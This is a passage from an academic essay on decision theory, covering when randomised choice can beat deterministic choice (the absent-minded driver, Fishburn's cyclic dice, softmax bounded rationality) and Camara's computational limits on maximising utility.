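which is an average of the options' own expected utilities. An average can't exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it, so at least one unmixed option does at least as well as the mixture. If the mixture gives any chance at all to an option that isn't among the best, it does strictly worse than the best. A maximiser can therefore toss a coin only between options that tie for best, and even then the toss is no better than simply taking one of them. For the driver at the stop sign, this happens when the chance of an officer is exactly 1 in 31.

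The same proof covers long plans with several coin tosses. An agent that remembers what it has seen and done could make all the tosses in advance, write down the results and follow the list. A randomised plan is then a lottery over fixed plans, at least one of which does as well as the randomised plan or better. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) gives a geometric version of this argument, in which the possible mixtures form a solid shape with the deterministic policies at its corners. A linear function on such a shape always reaches its maximum at a corner.

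The proof assumes that the agent ranks mixtures by expected utility, that the coin toss affects only which option the agent takes, and that the agent could have chosen any of those options without the coin. Whenever randomising seems strictly better, at least one of these assumptions fails.

### Deterministic but hard to predict

A maximiser can still be hard to predict, because it can break a tie in any way, and differently each time. People disagree about how often ties occur. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, quotes Montaigne's opinion that two options always differ at least slightly, and notes that other writers think real ties do happen. If the maximiser can also choose by tossing a coin, two tied options become infinitely many, one for every possible bias of the coin.

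An agent's choices can also vary because its surroundings are random. The traveller who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above one third follows a fixed rule, but a neighbour who never sees the forecast can only say that the traveller carries it on about two mornings in five.

The rule may also be complicated. The cleaning robot can make a choice after any of 1,023 histories, so it has 2¹⁰²³ deterministic policies, and each is the unique best policy for some utility function. Most of these policies look random. A robot that sweeps when the next binary digit of π is 1 and mops when it is 0 never randomises, but anyone who doesn't know the rule can only guess what it will do next.

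Requiring an agent to make the same choice in the same situation is therefore a weak constraint when the situation includes everything the agent takes into account. Observers usually see much less. To someone who didn't notice how many apples were in the basket, Sen's dinner guest would seem to decide at random whether to take one.

### Opponents who think ahead

In a penalty kick, the goalkeeper wants to dive to the side where the kicker shoots, and the kicker wants to shoot to the other side. Game theorists call this kind of game matching pennies. No pair of fixed choices is stable, because the losing player would rather switch. In the only Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own), each player chooses left or right with equal probability.

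Even in this game, rational players need not toss coins. Let q be the probability that the kicker shoots left, and suppose a dive to the correct side always saves the shot. Diving left then saves a fraction q of the shots, and diving right saves 1 − q. If q is not ½, one dive is better and the goalkeeper should choose it every time. If q is exactly ½, the goalkeeper may toss a coin or dive left in every match. In equilibrium, neither player has a reason to stop mixing or a positive reason to mix.

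If the goalkeeper thinks the kicker has a 60 per cent chance of shooting right, he expects to save 60 per cent of shots by diving right and 50 per cent by tossing a coin. The coin's advantage is that it saves half the shots whatever the kicker does. Icard mentions that Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 textbook recommended choosing at random as protection against human frailty. A goalkeeper facing a shrewder kicker may well expect to save fewer than half the shots by trying to outguess him, and then the coin has the higher expected utility. But in that case the kicker's shot depends on how the goalkeeper decides, so tossing the coin affects the shot as well as selecting the dive. This dependence is clearest in rock-paper-scissors against someone who learns your strategy before choosing, where any fixed choice loses and the best strategy is to play each option with equal probability.

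Zollman discusses a more fanciful version called Death in Damascus. A traveller must go to Aleppo or Damascus, and Death will wait for her in whichever city an oracle predicts. If the oracle can foresee any decision she makes but not how a coin will land, she is certain to die if she chooses a city herself and has an even chance of surviving if she tosses a coin. The toss helps her because the oracle can't foresee the result, and she would be at least as happy to go straight to Aleppo if the oracle couldn't foresee that. Zollman's other example is a host who offers a large cookie and a small one. He thinks guests who take the large one are greedy and guests who take the small one are too modest, but he approves of guests who toss a coin. A guest who wants his approval should toss, though she would do better still by pretending to obey the coin and taking the large cookie.

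A similar distinction applies to medical trials. A researcher who has to convince a regulator benefits from assigning patients to treatments at random, because the regulator might suspect her of rigging an assignment she chose herself. If she only wants to learn whether the treatment works, some deliberate assignment is, given her own beliefs, at least as informative as a random one. Defenders of randomised trials reply that nobody can list every factor that might distort the result, and that random assignment guards against the ones nobody thought of.

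### The driver who forgets

The clearest case for choosing by coin toss is a decision problem with no opponent. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, with a utility of 0. The second takes him home, with a utility of 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, with a utility of 1. The exits look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

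Without a coin he has only two plans. If he exits whenever he sees an exit, he leaves at the first and gets 0. If he never exits, he gets 1. Now suppose he continues with probability p at each exit, using a fresh toss each time. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, which has probability p(1 − p), and he reaches the motel with probability p². His expected utility is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

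| Probability of continuing | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1.25 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1 |

The best probability is p = 2/3, where the slope 4 − 6p is zero, giving an expected utility of 4/3. This is higher than either fixed plan gives, so he does better by randomising while still maximising expected utility with an ordinary utility function.

The proof fails because it assumes that tossing a coin only selects among things the agent could have done without it. This would be true if the driver tossed once in the bar and stuck to the result, and he would then get an average of 0 and 1. But on the road he tosses again at the second exit, so he may continue the first time and exit the second, which is the only way to get home. No fixed instruction he can follow produces that result. His expected utility is a curve in p instead of a straight line because the same p applies at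 both exits. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) make the point for games in general. With perfect memory, choosing a whole plan at random at the start is equivalent to choosing each action at random as it comes, but with imperfect memory the equivalence no longer holds.

Tossing a coin can be strictly better than every fixed choice only if the agent can't distinguish two points on the same path. John Isbell published this result in 1957, and Piccione and Rubinstein prove it. A traveller who hears the forecast and forgets it before packing has lost something valuable, but some fixed choice is still at least as good as tossing a coin. Isbell was thinking of organisations. A firm is in the driver's position if it must send one instruction to several agents who act in turn and can't tell them who goes first.

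Instead of using a coin, the driver could exit whenever the number plate of the nearest car ends in 0, 1 or 2. If the final digits are evenly spread and unrelated from one exit to the next, he continues with probability 0.7 and his expected payoff is 1.33, almost the maximum. This is a fixed rule, so whether he chooses deterministically depends on whether the number plate counts as part of his situation.

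Icard argues that the benefit of randomising extends to any agent with a finite memory, even one that can work out its best policy without any computational effort. Zollman, who is sceptical of most arguments for randomising, thinks the absent-minded driver example is perhaps the strongest one.

The example's authors were more interested in a puzzle that arises on the road. If the driver follows the best plan, he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three. Of every five exits he sees, three are first exits, so when he sees one he should think it is the first with probability 0.6. If he could now choose a new p for the rest of the journey, he would maximise

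0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p),

which is highest at p = 1/3. He seems to have a reason to drop the plan, although his tastes are the same and he always knew he would reach an exit.

Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that planning and acting involve different considerations but that there is no inconsistency. Their reply looks right if a decision at an exit covers only that exit. If the driver expects to follow the original plan at any other exit, exiting now is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 if this is the first exit, because he will then get 4 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. It is worth 1 if this is the second exit. The expected value of continuing is therefore 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 as well, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein also find that the best plan is consistent if the driver's decisions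 at different exits are treated as those of separate people.

### Machina's mother

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) describes a mother who would rather toss a coin for a treat than give it to Abbie or Ben outright, even though she has a perfect memory and no opponent. If the only outcomes are "Abbie gets it" and "Ben gets it", no utilities fit her preferences. She likes the two outcomes equally, so the expected utility of the coin toss is the average of two equal numbers, which can't be larger than either.

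Including the method of choosing in the outcome removes the conflict, as it did for the parent with the family car. If giving either child the treat has a utility of 1.1 when a fair coin toss decides and 1 when she picks, she maximises expected utility by tossing. The proof still holds, because the toss leads to outcomes that she can't bring about by picking, so it isn't a mixture of the two ways of picking. The proof does imply that if she has two fair coins, she gains nothing by tossing a third to decide which of them to use.

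Zollman accepts that this works but points out that the toss then no longer counts as randomising between her original options. Keeping the simpler outcomes, however, leaves her open to Ben's demand for a second toss. Anyone who strictly prefers a mixture to one of its parts faces the same problem when the coin picks that part, and would rather not learn the result of the toss.

Segal's *Randomization and Fairness* keeps the simpler outcomes and replaces independence with other conditions. If the mother is indifferent between two allocations, she must also be indifferent to which allocation goes with which side of a biased coin. If, in addition, one of the children prefers one of the two allocations, she must prefer a fair toss to either. Segal proves that she then ranks allocations by a quadratic function of the children's expected utilities. An example is a + b + ab, where a and b are Abbie's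 and Ben's chances of the treat. Giving it to either child outright scores 1, a toss with a 70 per cent chance for Abbie scores 1.21, and a fair toss scores 1.25.

Schwarz argues in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes* that the dispute between these approaches is largely verbal, because economists who define utility over material goods are studying a different topic from philosophers who define it over whatever the agent ultimately cares about. He also rejects the limits that Broome and Gustafsson put on redescription. Suppose someone has an irrational preference for x over y and pays to get x. On Broome and Gustafsson's view, she violates expected utility theory because her utility function isn't allowed to distinguish the two. Schwarz thinks it is more accurate to say that her desire is irrational but she is pursuing it perfectly well. If he is right, a taste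 for tossing coins can never refute expected utility theory, whether the agent cares about fairness or simply enjoys the toss.

### Rules that favour a mixture

Agents that really do follow a rule other than maximising expected utility may need to randomise. One example is the delivery firm that limits its average delay. Tossing a coin to choose between its punctual plan A and its late plan B gives an average of 7.5 deliveries and an average delay of exactly ten minutes, the most the firm allows, so the firm strictly prefers the toss to either plan.

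Caution about unknown probabilities can have the same effect. Zollman describes a traveller choosing between a short trip, on which any delay would make her miss her connection, and a long one. She knows only that the chance of a delay is between 20 and 70 per cent, and she chooses the option with the highest expected utility in the worst case. Suppose the short trip has a utility of 1 without a delay and 0 with one. The long trip has a utility of 0.2 without a delay, because she will regret the wasted hours, and 0.7 with one.

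| | If the chance of delay is 20% | If it is 70% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short trip | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Long trip | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.3 |
| Fair coin toss | 0.55 | 0.425 | 0.425 |

She strictly prefers the toss because each trip is good in the cases where the other is bad. When she learns the result of the toss, her worst case falls back to 0.3.

Buchak's risk-weighted theory can favour or oppose mixing. Zollman gives an example with r(p) = √p, which gives extra weight to unlikely gains. A₁ has a 10 per cent chance of −10 and otherwise gives 2, while A₂ has a 10 per cent chance of 10 and otherwise gives −2. They score about 1.38 and 1.79, but choosing A₁ with a probability of about 0.517 and A₂ otherwise scores about 2.42. Doody shows in *Risk-Taking and Tie-Breaking* that a cautious agent, whose r is convex, should often refuse to break a tie by tossing a coin. The coffee drinker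 with r(p) = (p + p²)/2 is indifferent between three quarters of a cup for certain and an even chance of two cups or none. Tossing a coin to choose between them is worth only about 0.69 cups to her, so she should just pick one.

### Dice that beat each other in a circle

An agent that also gives up transitivity may have no best option. In 1970, Martin Gardner described three dice that show how this can happen.

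| Die | Faces |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 6 |
| C | 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5 |

Two players each roll a die and the higher number wins. A beats B when A shows a 4 and B shows a 3, which has probability 5/6 × 5/6 = 25/36. B beats C with probability 21/36, and C beats A with probability 21/36. Someone who prefers the die that is more likely to win therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Her ranking of the numbers is transitive, since a higher number is always better, and the cycle appears only in her preferences among the dice, which are lotteries over those numbers.

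Gilbert and Spanjaard, in *Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility*, use the dice to explain a theory that Peter Fishburn developed in the 1980s. It replaces the utility of each outcome with a number φ(x, y) for each pair of outcomes, which measures how strongly the agent prefers x to y. The theory is called skew-symmetric because φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y). It is bilinear because the value for two lotteries p and q is the average of φ(x, y) over all pairs of results:

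φ(p, q) = Σ p(x)q(y)φ(x, y).

The agent prefers p to q when φ(p, q) is positive. For the dice, let φ(x, y) be 1 if x is the higher number, −1 if it is the lower and 0 if they are equal. Then φ(p, q) is the chance that p wins minus the chance that q wins, so

φ(A, B) = 14/36, φ(B, C) = 6/36 and φ(C, A) = 6/36.

Expected utility is the special case in which φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y). In that case, the three values of φ around any cycle of three options add up to zero, so they can't all be positive. For the dice, they add up to 26/36. Weighted utility lies between the two theories because it keeps transitivity and gives up only independence. Brandt notes in *Randomized Mechanisms Beyond Expected Utility* that the general theory requires neither transitivity nor independence.

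Whichever die the player holds, she would rather have another. But suppose she lets chance choose her die, with probabilities a, b and c for A, B and C. In thirty-sixths, her margins are

- 6c − 14b against die A,
- 14a − 6c against die B,
- 6b − 6a against die C.

For no die to beat the mixture, all three must be zero or more, so 14a ≥ 6c, 6c ≥ 14b and b ≥ a. Together these give 14a ≥ 6c ≥ 14b ≥ 14a, which is possible only if all the terms are equal. Hence b = a and c = 7a/3. Since the probabilities add up to 1, a = b = 3/13 and c = 7/13. C gets the largest share because each die's share is proportional to the margin between the other two, and A beats B by the largest margin.

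This mixture wins exactly as often as it loses against each die, and therefore against any mixture of them. Fishburn proved that every finite set of options has a mixture that nothing beats. The dice mixture isn't better than any single die, but it is the only choice that leaves the player with nothing she would rather have. Once the random draw gives her die A, though, she would rather have C.

### Finding a plan

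Gilbert and Spanjaard study agents with such preferences who make a series of choices with chance events in between. A plan fixes what to do at every point the agent might reach. An expected utility maximiser can find the best plan quickly by working backwards from the end, because every part of a best plan is itself best from that point on. Agents whose preferences violate independence can't rely on this, as the two-stage version of Allais's problem showed. They have to compare whole plans, and the number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

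When preferences form a cycle, every plan may lose to some other plan, so Gilbert and Spanjaard look for the plan whose worst defeat is smallest. How hard that plan is to find depends on whether the agent may randomise.

| | Fixed choices only | Randomised choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Skew-symmetric bilinear utility | NP-hard | Polynomial time |
| Weighted utility | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |

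A randomised plan is a list of probabilities that must satisfy linear constraints, so linear programming can search all such plans at once. It is also easy to find the rival that most defeats a given plan by working backwards as usual, with φ(x, given plan) as the utility of each outcome x. If the agent may not randomise, every probability must be 0 or 1, so the search must cover separate points instead of one connected region.

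The two columns describe different problems, however, because randomising can also lead to a better answer. With the dice, the best fixed choices are A and C, which each lose to some other die by 6/36, while the best mixture doesn't lose to any die. Randomising gives an expected utility maximiser neither a better answer nor an easier search, since its best plan was already deterministic and easy to find.

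### When deliberation has a cost

Apart from the forgetful driver, all these agents are supposed to follow their decision rule exactly. Real agents often have far too many options to examine. Ortega and colleagues model this by charging an agent for how far deliberation moves its choices away from a default. Let Q(x) be the probability that it would choose x without thinking, and P(x) the probability that it chooses x after thinking. The agent picks P to maximise

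Σ P(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)].

The first sum is expected utility. The second measures how much information it takes to get from Q to P, and is zero if the two are the same. The inverse temperature, β, is large when deliberation takes few resources.

To find the best P, consider moving a tiny amount of probability from option y to option x. Per unit of probability moved, the agent gains U(x) − U(y) in expected utility and pays an extra

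(1/β) (ln[P(x)/Q(x)] − ln[P(y)/Q(y)]).

This extra penalty rises as more probability moves, so the agent should stop when the gain equals the penalty. At that point, P(x)/Q(x) is e^(β(U(x) − U(y))) times P(y)/Q(y). Since this holds for every pair of options, P(x) is proportional to Q(x)e^(βU(x)), a formula known as softmax.

Suppose there are two options, the default is an even chance of each, and one has a utility 1 higher than the other.

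| β | Chance of choosing the better option |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 5 | 99.3% |

As β grows, the agent approaches an exact maximiser. At β = 1, with utilities of 1 and 0, the softmax choice has a net score of about 0.62. Choosing at random, without thinking, scores 0.5. Always choosing the better option scores only about 0.31, because the penalty for certainty is ln 2, or about 0.69.

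This doesn't conflict with the proof about coins, which assumes that a mixture scores the average of the options in it. The information cost depends on the probabilities, so a mixture can score more than any of them. The cost formula is an assumption, though, and a strange one for an agent that already knows which option is better. Such an agent's default would give that option a probability of 1, so its choices would no longer be random.

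The model makes more sense as a description of a search. Suppose the agent draws options at random from Q, accepts each with probability e^(−β(U* − U)), and stops at the first one it accepts. Here U* is the highest utility it could hope for. Its choices then follow the softmax formula exactly. Ortega and colleagues simulated such a search over a million policies, with utilities equal to the squares of evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. A policy picked at random has an average utility of 0.33. By the formula, an agent with β = 5 inspects about 9 policies and gets an average utility of 0.76, while one with β = 10 inspects about 19 and gets 0.89. These figures would hardly change with a billion policies spread in the same way, whereas an exact maximiser would have to inspect them all. Inspecting policies in a random order also protects the agent from an adversary who knows how it searches and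 would otherwise put the good policies last.

### What random choices reveal

An agent that never chooses at random can also produce the 73 per cent in the table. In a random-utility model, the utility of each option fluctuates from one occasion to the next, and the agent always takes the option with the highest utility at the time. If the fluctuations are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the choice frequencies match the softmax formula exactly. The adviser whose favourite meeting place depended on where she had just taught is a simple example of fluctuating utility.

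Memory is one possible source of the fluctuation. In *Limited Memory, Learning, and Stochastic Choice* by Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2024), people base each decision on a random subset of their past experiences. If their behaviour settles down in the long run, their choice frequencies match those of a random-utility model. *Selective Memory Equilibrium* (2025) gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to the gym who remembers only a few earlier visits, different ones each time. She could seem fickle even if she always does what looks best given what she remembers.

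Others randomise on purpose. Zollman observes that people go to some trouble to toss a coin and often insist on a fair one, which makes little sense if they are just breaking a tie, because any coin or none would do. Choice frequencies alone can't distinguish these people from the person at the gym, but offering to sell them a coin toss might. Machina's mother would pay for the toss, but someone whose tastes fluctuate would have no reason to, because she still has a favourite at the moment of choice and the toss might give her the other option.

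In his work on AI agents, Thornley, who described the owner of the Fabergé egg, takes an agent to prefer X to Y if it reliably chooses X when it could have Y. If it chooses randomly, sometimes taking X and sometimes Y, he takes it to lack a preference between them. Adding a dollar to X distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap, as it did in the egg's case. An indifferent agent should then take X every time, while one with a gap will go on choosing both.

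The test is reliable for exact maximisers but much less reliable for inexact ones. A softmax chooser with β = 1 takes the worse option 27 per cent of the time when the options differ by 1 unit of utility, so by this standard it has no preference, even though its utility function ranks the two. Adding a dollar may not help much either. If the dollar is worth 0.01 units of utility, an indifferent softmax chooser with β = 1 takes the improved option 50.25 per cent of the time instead of 50, and detecting that difference with any confidence would take well over a hundred thousand choices. A bigger bonus works better. If it is worth 5 units, the indifferent chooser takes the improved option 99.3 per cent of the time, so an agent that still chooses both about equally often probably has a real gap.

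## Whether a goal must be simple to be maximised

An agent that searches only a few options because deliberation takes effort fails to maximise its utility function. If complicated goals take more effort to pursue than simple ones, limited agents might be able to maximise only simple goals, even though the axioms permit any goal.

Suppose an agent cares about ten yes-or-no attributes, which give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible outcomes. It can rank these without ties in 1,024! (1,024 × 1,023 × … × 1) ways, and every one of these rankings satisfies the axioms.

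A description of b bits can distinguish only 2ᵇ cases, so picking out one ranking from all the others takes about log₂(1,024!) ≈ 8,769 bits. Some rankings have much shorter descriptions, such as "the more attributes the better, with ties in alphabetical order", but there are far fewer short descriptions than rankings. In any given language, fewer than one ranking in 10³⁰ has a description shorter than 8,669 bits.

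Suppose the agent instead has an additive utility function, with one weight for each attribute. It can compare two outcomes by cancelling the attributes they share and comparing the weights that remain, for example by checking whether w₁ + w₄ is greater than w₂. Each of the ten weights can be on the left, on the right or absent, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 cases. One case has no weights, and the rest form pairs that are the same comparison with the sides swapped, so there are 29,524 different comparisons.

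The ten weights are the coordinates of a point in ten-dimensional space. Each question corresponds to a flat boundary through the origin, called a hyperplane, such as w₁ + w₄ = w₂. The answer is yes on one side and no on the other, so two agents have the same ranking exactly when their points lie in the same region between the boundaries. In d dimensions, m such boundaries create at most

2[C(m − 1, 0) + C(m − 1, 1) + … + C(m − 1, d − 1)]

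regions, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m. With m = 29,524 and d = 10, this is about 2¹¹⁶. An additive ranking therefore takes at most about 116 bits, while a typical ranking takes about 75 times as many.

Both figures cover only the ranking, and recording the gaps between utilities would take more bits. 8,769 bits is only about a kilobyte, which any computer can store. A typical ranking would take about 5 terabytes with 40 attributes, and no computer could hold one with 100. Because memory is limited, an agent with many concerns must have a goal with some compact description, but that description can still contain thousands of conditions and exceptions.

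A goal that is simple to state may also be hard to pursue. The utility function (x₁ + x₂ + …)² fits on one line, but it can be harder to maximise than a sum of a hundred unrelated functions, each with a long list of exceptions.

### Many decisions at once

The most serious argument that computation limits what an agent can maximise is in economist Modibo Camara's *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2021). In Camara's model, an outcome is a list of numbers x₁ to xₙ, such as the income from each of n investments or the amount of each of n products. For each number, the agent picks one gamble from a short list. The choice for one number doesn't restrict the choices for the others, though several gambles may depend on the same events. Camara calls this a product menu. With two gambles for each of 100 numbers, the menu lists only 200 gambles, but the agent can combine them in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, or about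 10³⁰.

A way of choosing is tractable if some algorithm can carry it out in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the menu's description. For example, if the time grows as the cube of the length, doubling the length multiplies the time by eight. Trying every package isn't tractable, because each extra decision with two options doubles the work.

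Camara counts an agent as rational if, for some continuous utility function, it picks an option with the highest expected utility from every menu. The menus must include every product menu and every choice between two lotteries.

An additive utility function makes this easy. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the gambles depend on the same events. The agent can therefore make each decision separately, which Camara calls narrow choice bracketing, and evaluate 200 gambles instead of 10³⁰ packages.

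Suppose that the utility function is symmetric, meaning that swapping the values of two attributes doesn't change the utility. An investor who cares only about her total income has such a function. Camara proves that exact maximisation is then NP-hard unless the function is additively separable. If P ≠ NP (the widely believed conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find), no tractable method can do it. Such an investor can therefore maximise her utility tractably only if it is linear in money. If her utility is logarithmic, she can still work out how much to put into one startup, but she can't always find the best combination from a long menu of products.

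### How an interaction can hide a hard problem

Suppose a host has to decide whether to hold a party outdoors or indoors, whether to play music, and whether to serve wine. Each of four guests has two wishes and will be happy if at least one comes true.

| Guest | Wishes |
|---|---|
| Dora | Outdoors, music |
| Emil | Indoors, music |
| Faye | Quiet, wine |
| Gus | Quiet, no wine |

Music makes Dora and Emil happy but leaves Faye and Gus wanting opposite things, and quiet does the reverse. The host can therefore please at most three guests, and can find this out by trying all eight plans. With hundreds of decisions and guests, there are too many plans to try. Computer scientists call the problem of pleasing as many guests as possible MAX 2-SAT, and it is NP-hard.

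Camara turns the problem into a choice between gambles. Somebody draws a guest's name at random, and each option pays 1 if it grants one of that guest's wishes and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent's utility is the largest payment it gets, which is 1 if the guest is happy and 0 if not. Its expected utility is then the share of guests who are happy. An agent that could quickly maximise this expected utility on every menu could quickly solve every MAX 2-SAT problem.

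The agent whose utility is the square of its total payment needs a different set of gambles, because it would count a guest with two granted wishes four times as much as a guest with one. Camara splits each guest's draw into three equally likely cases and adjusts the payments. These are the payments when somebody draws Dora's name:

| Case | Outdoors | Indoors | Music | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
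| 1 | 0.816 | 0 | 0.816 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Here 0.816 is √(2/3), and the choice about wine adds nothing in these cases. If the host picks outdoors and music, the squared totals are 2.67, 1 and 1, which average 1.56. Outdoors and quiet gives 0.67, 0 and 4, and indoors and music gives 0.67, 4 and 0, so both have the same average of 1.56. Only indoors and quiet, which grants neither wish, has a lower average, 0.67. The agent therefore maximises its expected utility by pleasing as many guests as possible.

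The square of x₁ + x₂ is x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂. The argument depends on the last term, the interaction, because without it the agent would value each option separately. Camara's full proof gives suitable payments for every symmetric utility function that fails the coin-toss test for additivity. One failure is enough because symmetry means the same interaction occurs between every pair of attributes.

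### Conditions that stay manageable

Many goals aren't symmetric, and some of these can include conditions and remain tractable. In one of Camara's examples, a consumer chooses where to live and whether to buy sunscreen and a winter coat. Suppose each purchase changes her utility as follows, after allowing for its price.

| | Sunscreen | Coat |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny city | +5 | −1 |
| Cold city | −1 | +4 |

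If both products are available, she moves to the sunny city, buys only sunscreen and gets 5. If the shops have no sunscreen, she moves to the cold city, buys a coat and gets 4. So whether she buys a coat depends on whether she can get sunscreen, although her utility function has no term that combines the two.

She can still choose quickly. For each city, she decides about each product separately, then compares the two cities. With 100 products, she makes 200 small decisions and one comparison, instead of examining 2¹⁰¹ plans. Camara calls this kind of procedure dynamic choice bracketing. It works here because her utility function is a sum of overlapping factors, like that of the traveller whose item and lunch both depended on the weather.

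Camara uses a graph to describe how much interaction between attributes is manageable. The graph has a dot for each attribute, and a line joins two dots if the pair fails the coin-toss test at some setting of the other attributes. The Hadwiger number is the size of the largest group of dots, all joined to each other, that one can produce by deleting dots and merging neighbours. Merging matters because two attributes can affect each other through a third, as sunscreen and coats do through the city.

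The consumer's graph has a Hadwiger number of 2, however many products there are, because every line in it connects to the city. Another shopper considers cereal, milk and jam together, the two kinds of meat together, the two kinds of fruit together, and napkins separately. Her graph has a Hadwiger number of 3 because her largest group contains three items. For an investor with logarithmic utility for total income, every pair of attributes interacts, so the Hadwiger number equals the number of investments.

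A utility function is "Hadwiger separable" if this number grows at most logarithmically with the number of attributes, so that doubling the attributes adds at most a roughly fixed amount. Camara proves that exact maximisation is tractable only if the utility function is Hadwiger separable. The proof assumes a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, roughly that certain logic problems take exponential time even with a limited amount of material prepared in advance.

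Camara also claims the converse, that Hadwiger separability is enough for tractability on product menus. This seems too strong. A planar graph, which can be drawn without crossing lines, has a Hadwiger number of at most 4, however many dots it has. But MAX 2-SAT is still NP-hard when the pairs of decisions that guests care about form a planar graph. Camara's limit on what an agent can maximise doesn't depend on the converse, but the real limit may be tighter.

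### Doing better by breaking the axioms

An agent with an intractable goal can still satisfy the axioms by maximising an easier utility function instead. Camara shows that this can serve the original goal very badly.

Suppose somebody will draw one of 102 tickets, numbered 1 to 102, and a woman has 100 bets to place, numbered 1 to 100. She can place each bet either on the ticket with the same number or on the pair 101 and 102, which wins if either ticket is drawn. Each winning bet pays $1, and her utility is the square root of her total winnings.

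If she considers each bet separately, she places it on the pair because it has two chances of winning instead of one. With all 100 bets on the pair, she has a 2 in 102 chance of $100, so her expected utility is 10 × 2/102, or about 0.20. She would do better with one bet on the pair and each of the other 99 on a different single ticket. She would win exactly $1 unless the one ticket without a bet came up, for an expected utility of 101/102, or about 0.99. Considering the bets separately gets her about a fifth of that. With 10,000 bets and 10,002 tickets, it would get her about 2 per cent of what she could get by spreading them in the same way.

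A greedy method avoids this loss. It takes the bets in order and places each where it adds most to her expected utility, given the bets already placed and regardless of those still to come. It places the first bet on the pair. Placing the second there too would add only 0.008, because a second dollar adds less than the first, while placing it on ticket 2 adds 0.010. The same is true of every later bet, so the greedy method finds the best plan. It doesn't always do so, but Camara proves that it gets at least half of the maximum expected utility on every product menu, provided that utility never falls as the amount grows and that returns diminish.

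No tractable method that satisfies the axioms can guarantee any fixed fraction of the maximum for goals like this one as the number of decisions grows. This is because such a method must maximise a Hadwiger separable function, which has a large group of attributes that don't interact. The agent can therefore do badly on a menu like the one with the tickets, because it doesn't consider those attributes together. Camara calls the result a trilemma. For many goals, an agent can do any two of the following, but not all three: choose tractably, come reasonably close to the best result, and satisfy the axioms. The proof assumes a conjecture somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP but weaker than the one behind the Hadwiger theorem.

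The greedy method gives earlier decisions priority over later ones, and Camara points out that it violates continuity. The agent can do better by running both the greedy method and any tractable method that satisfies the axioms, then taking whichever package has the higher expected utility under its real goal. This combination never does worse than the method that satisfies the axioms, and it keeps the guarantee of one half. But the agent's preference between two packages can then depend on which other packages are available.

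*High-Dimensional Decision Theory* (Camara 2020), an earlier version of the paper, applies this to an insurance company that accepts or rejects contracts with many clients. The payouts may all depend on the same wildfires or mortgage defaults, and the company's utility is the logarithm of its total. An outside analyst who expects the company's decisions to fit some utility function is in effect expecting it to manage its risks badly.

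The figure of one half depends on setting the utility of getting nothing at 0, as Camara does. If the woman's utilities were all 10 units higher, she would get 93 per cent of the maximum by placing every bet on the pair. Whatever the scale, the combined method is at least as good as the consistent one on every menu. But Camara's model considers one menu at a time and has no trader who could exploit an inconsistent agent over a series of trades. If such traders are common, the money pump arguments give the agent a reason to accept some loss to stay consistent.

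### People who decide one thing at a time

Camara presents narrow bracketing as a prediction, and people often bracket narrowly. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to make two decisions together.

| Decision | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | $240 for certain | 25% chance of $1,000 |
| Loss | Lose $750 for certain | 75% chance of losing $1,000 |

Seventy-three per cent of people chose the safe gain and the risky loss. Together, these choices give a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The opposite choices give a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case.

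These people can still satisfy the axioms if an outcome lists the two results separately. Their utility function is then a sum of two terms, one reflecting their caution about the gain and the other their risk-taking with the loss. If only total money counts, they have given up $10. Camara's definition of rationality allows the results to be listed separately, though Camara acknowledges that the utility function may look odd because it treats money from different sources differently.

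Ellis and Freeman (2024), in *Revealing choice bracketing*, tested this more directly in experiments on investing, sharing money and shopping. Between 40 and 43 per cent of participants made choices consistent with narrow bracketing, and between 0 and 16 per cent made choices consistent with considering all their decisions together.

This evidence agrees with Camara's prediction but gives little support to Camara's explanation for it. Tversky and Kahneman's problem has only four combinations, so nobody needed to bracket to avoid an exponential amount of work. People may bracket from habit, since most of their decisions come in much larger numbers, or because they don't notice that two decisions are connected.

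Bracketing doesn't always lead to an additive utility function. *Separable joint choices* (2025) defines choices as separable when what someone chooses in some dimensions never depends on what she chooses in the others. The definition therefore also covers people whose choices fit no utility function.

Ke and Zhang (2026), in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*, keep a utility function within each bracket but combine the brackets more freely. In one version of their theory, the agent works out an expected utility for each attribute and then ranks lotteries by

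v(E[u₁(x₁)], …, E[uₙ(xₙ)]),

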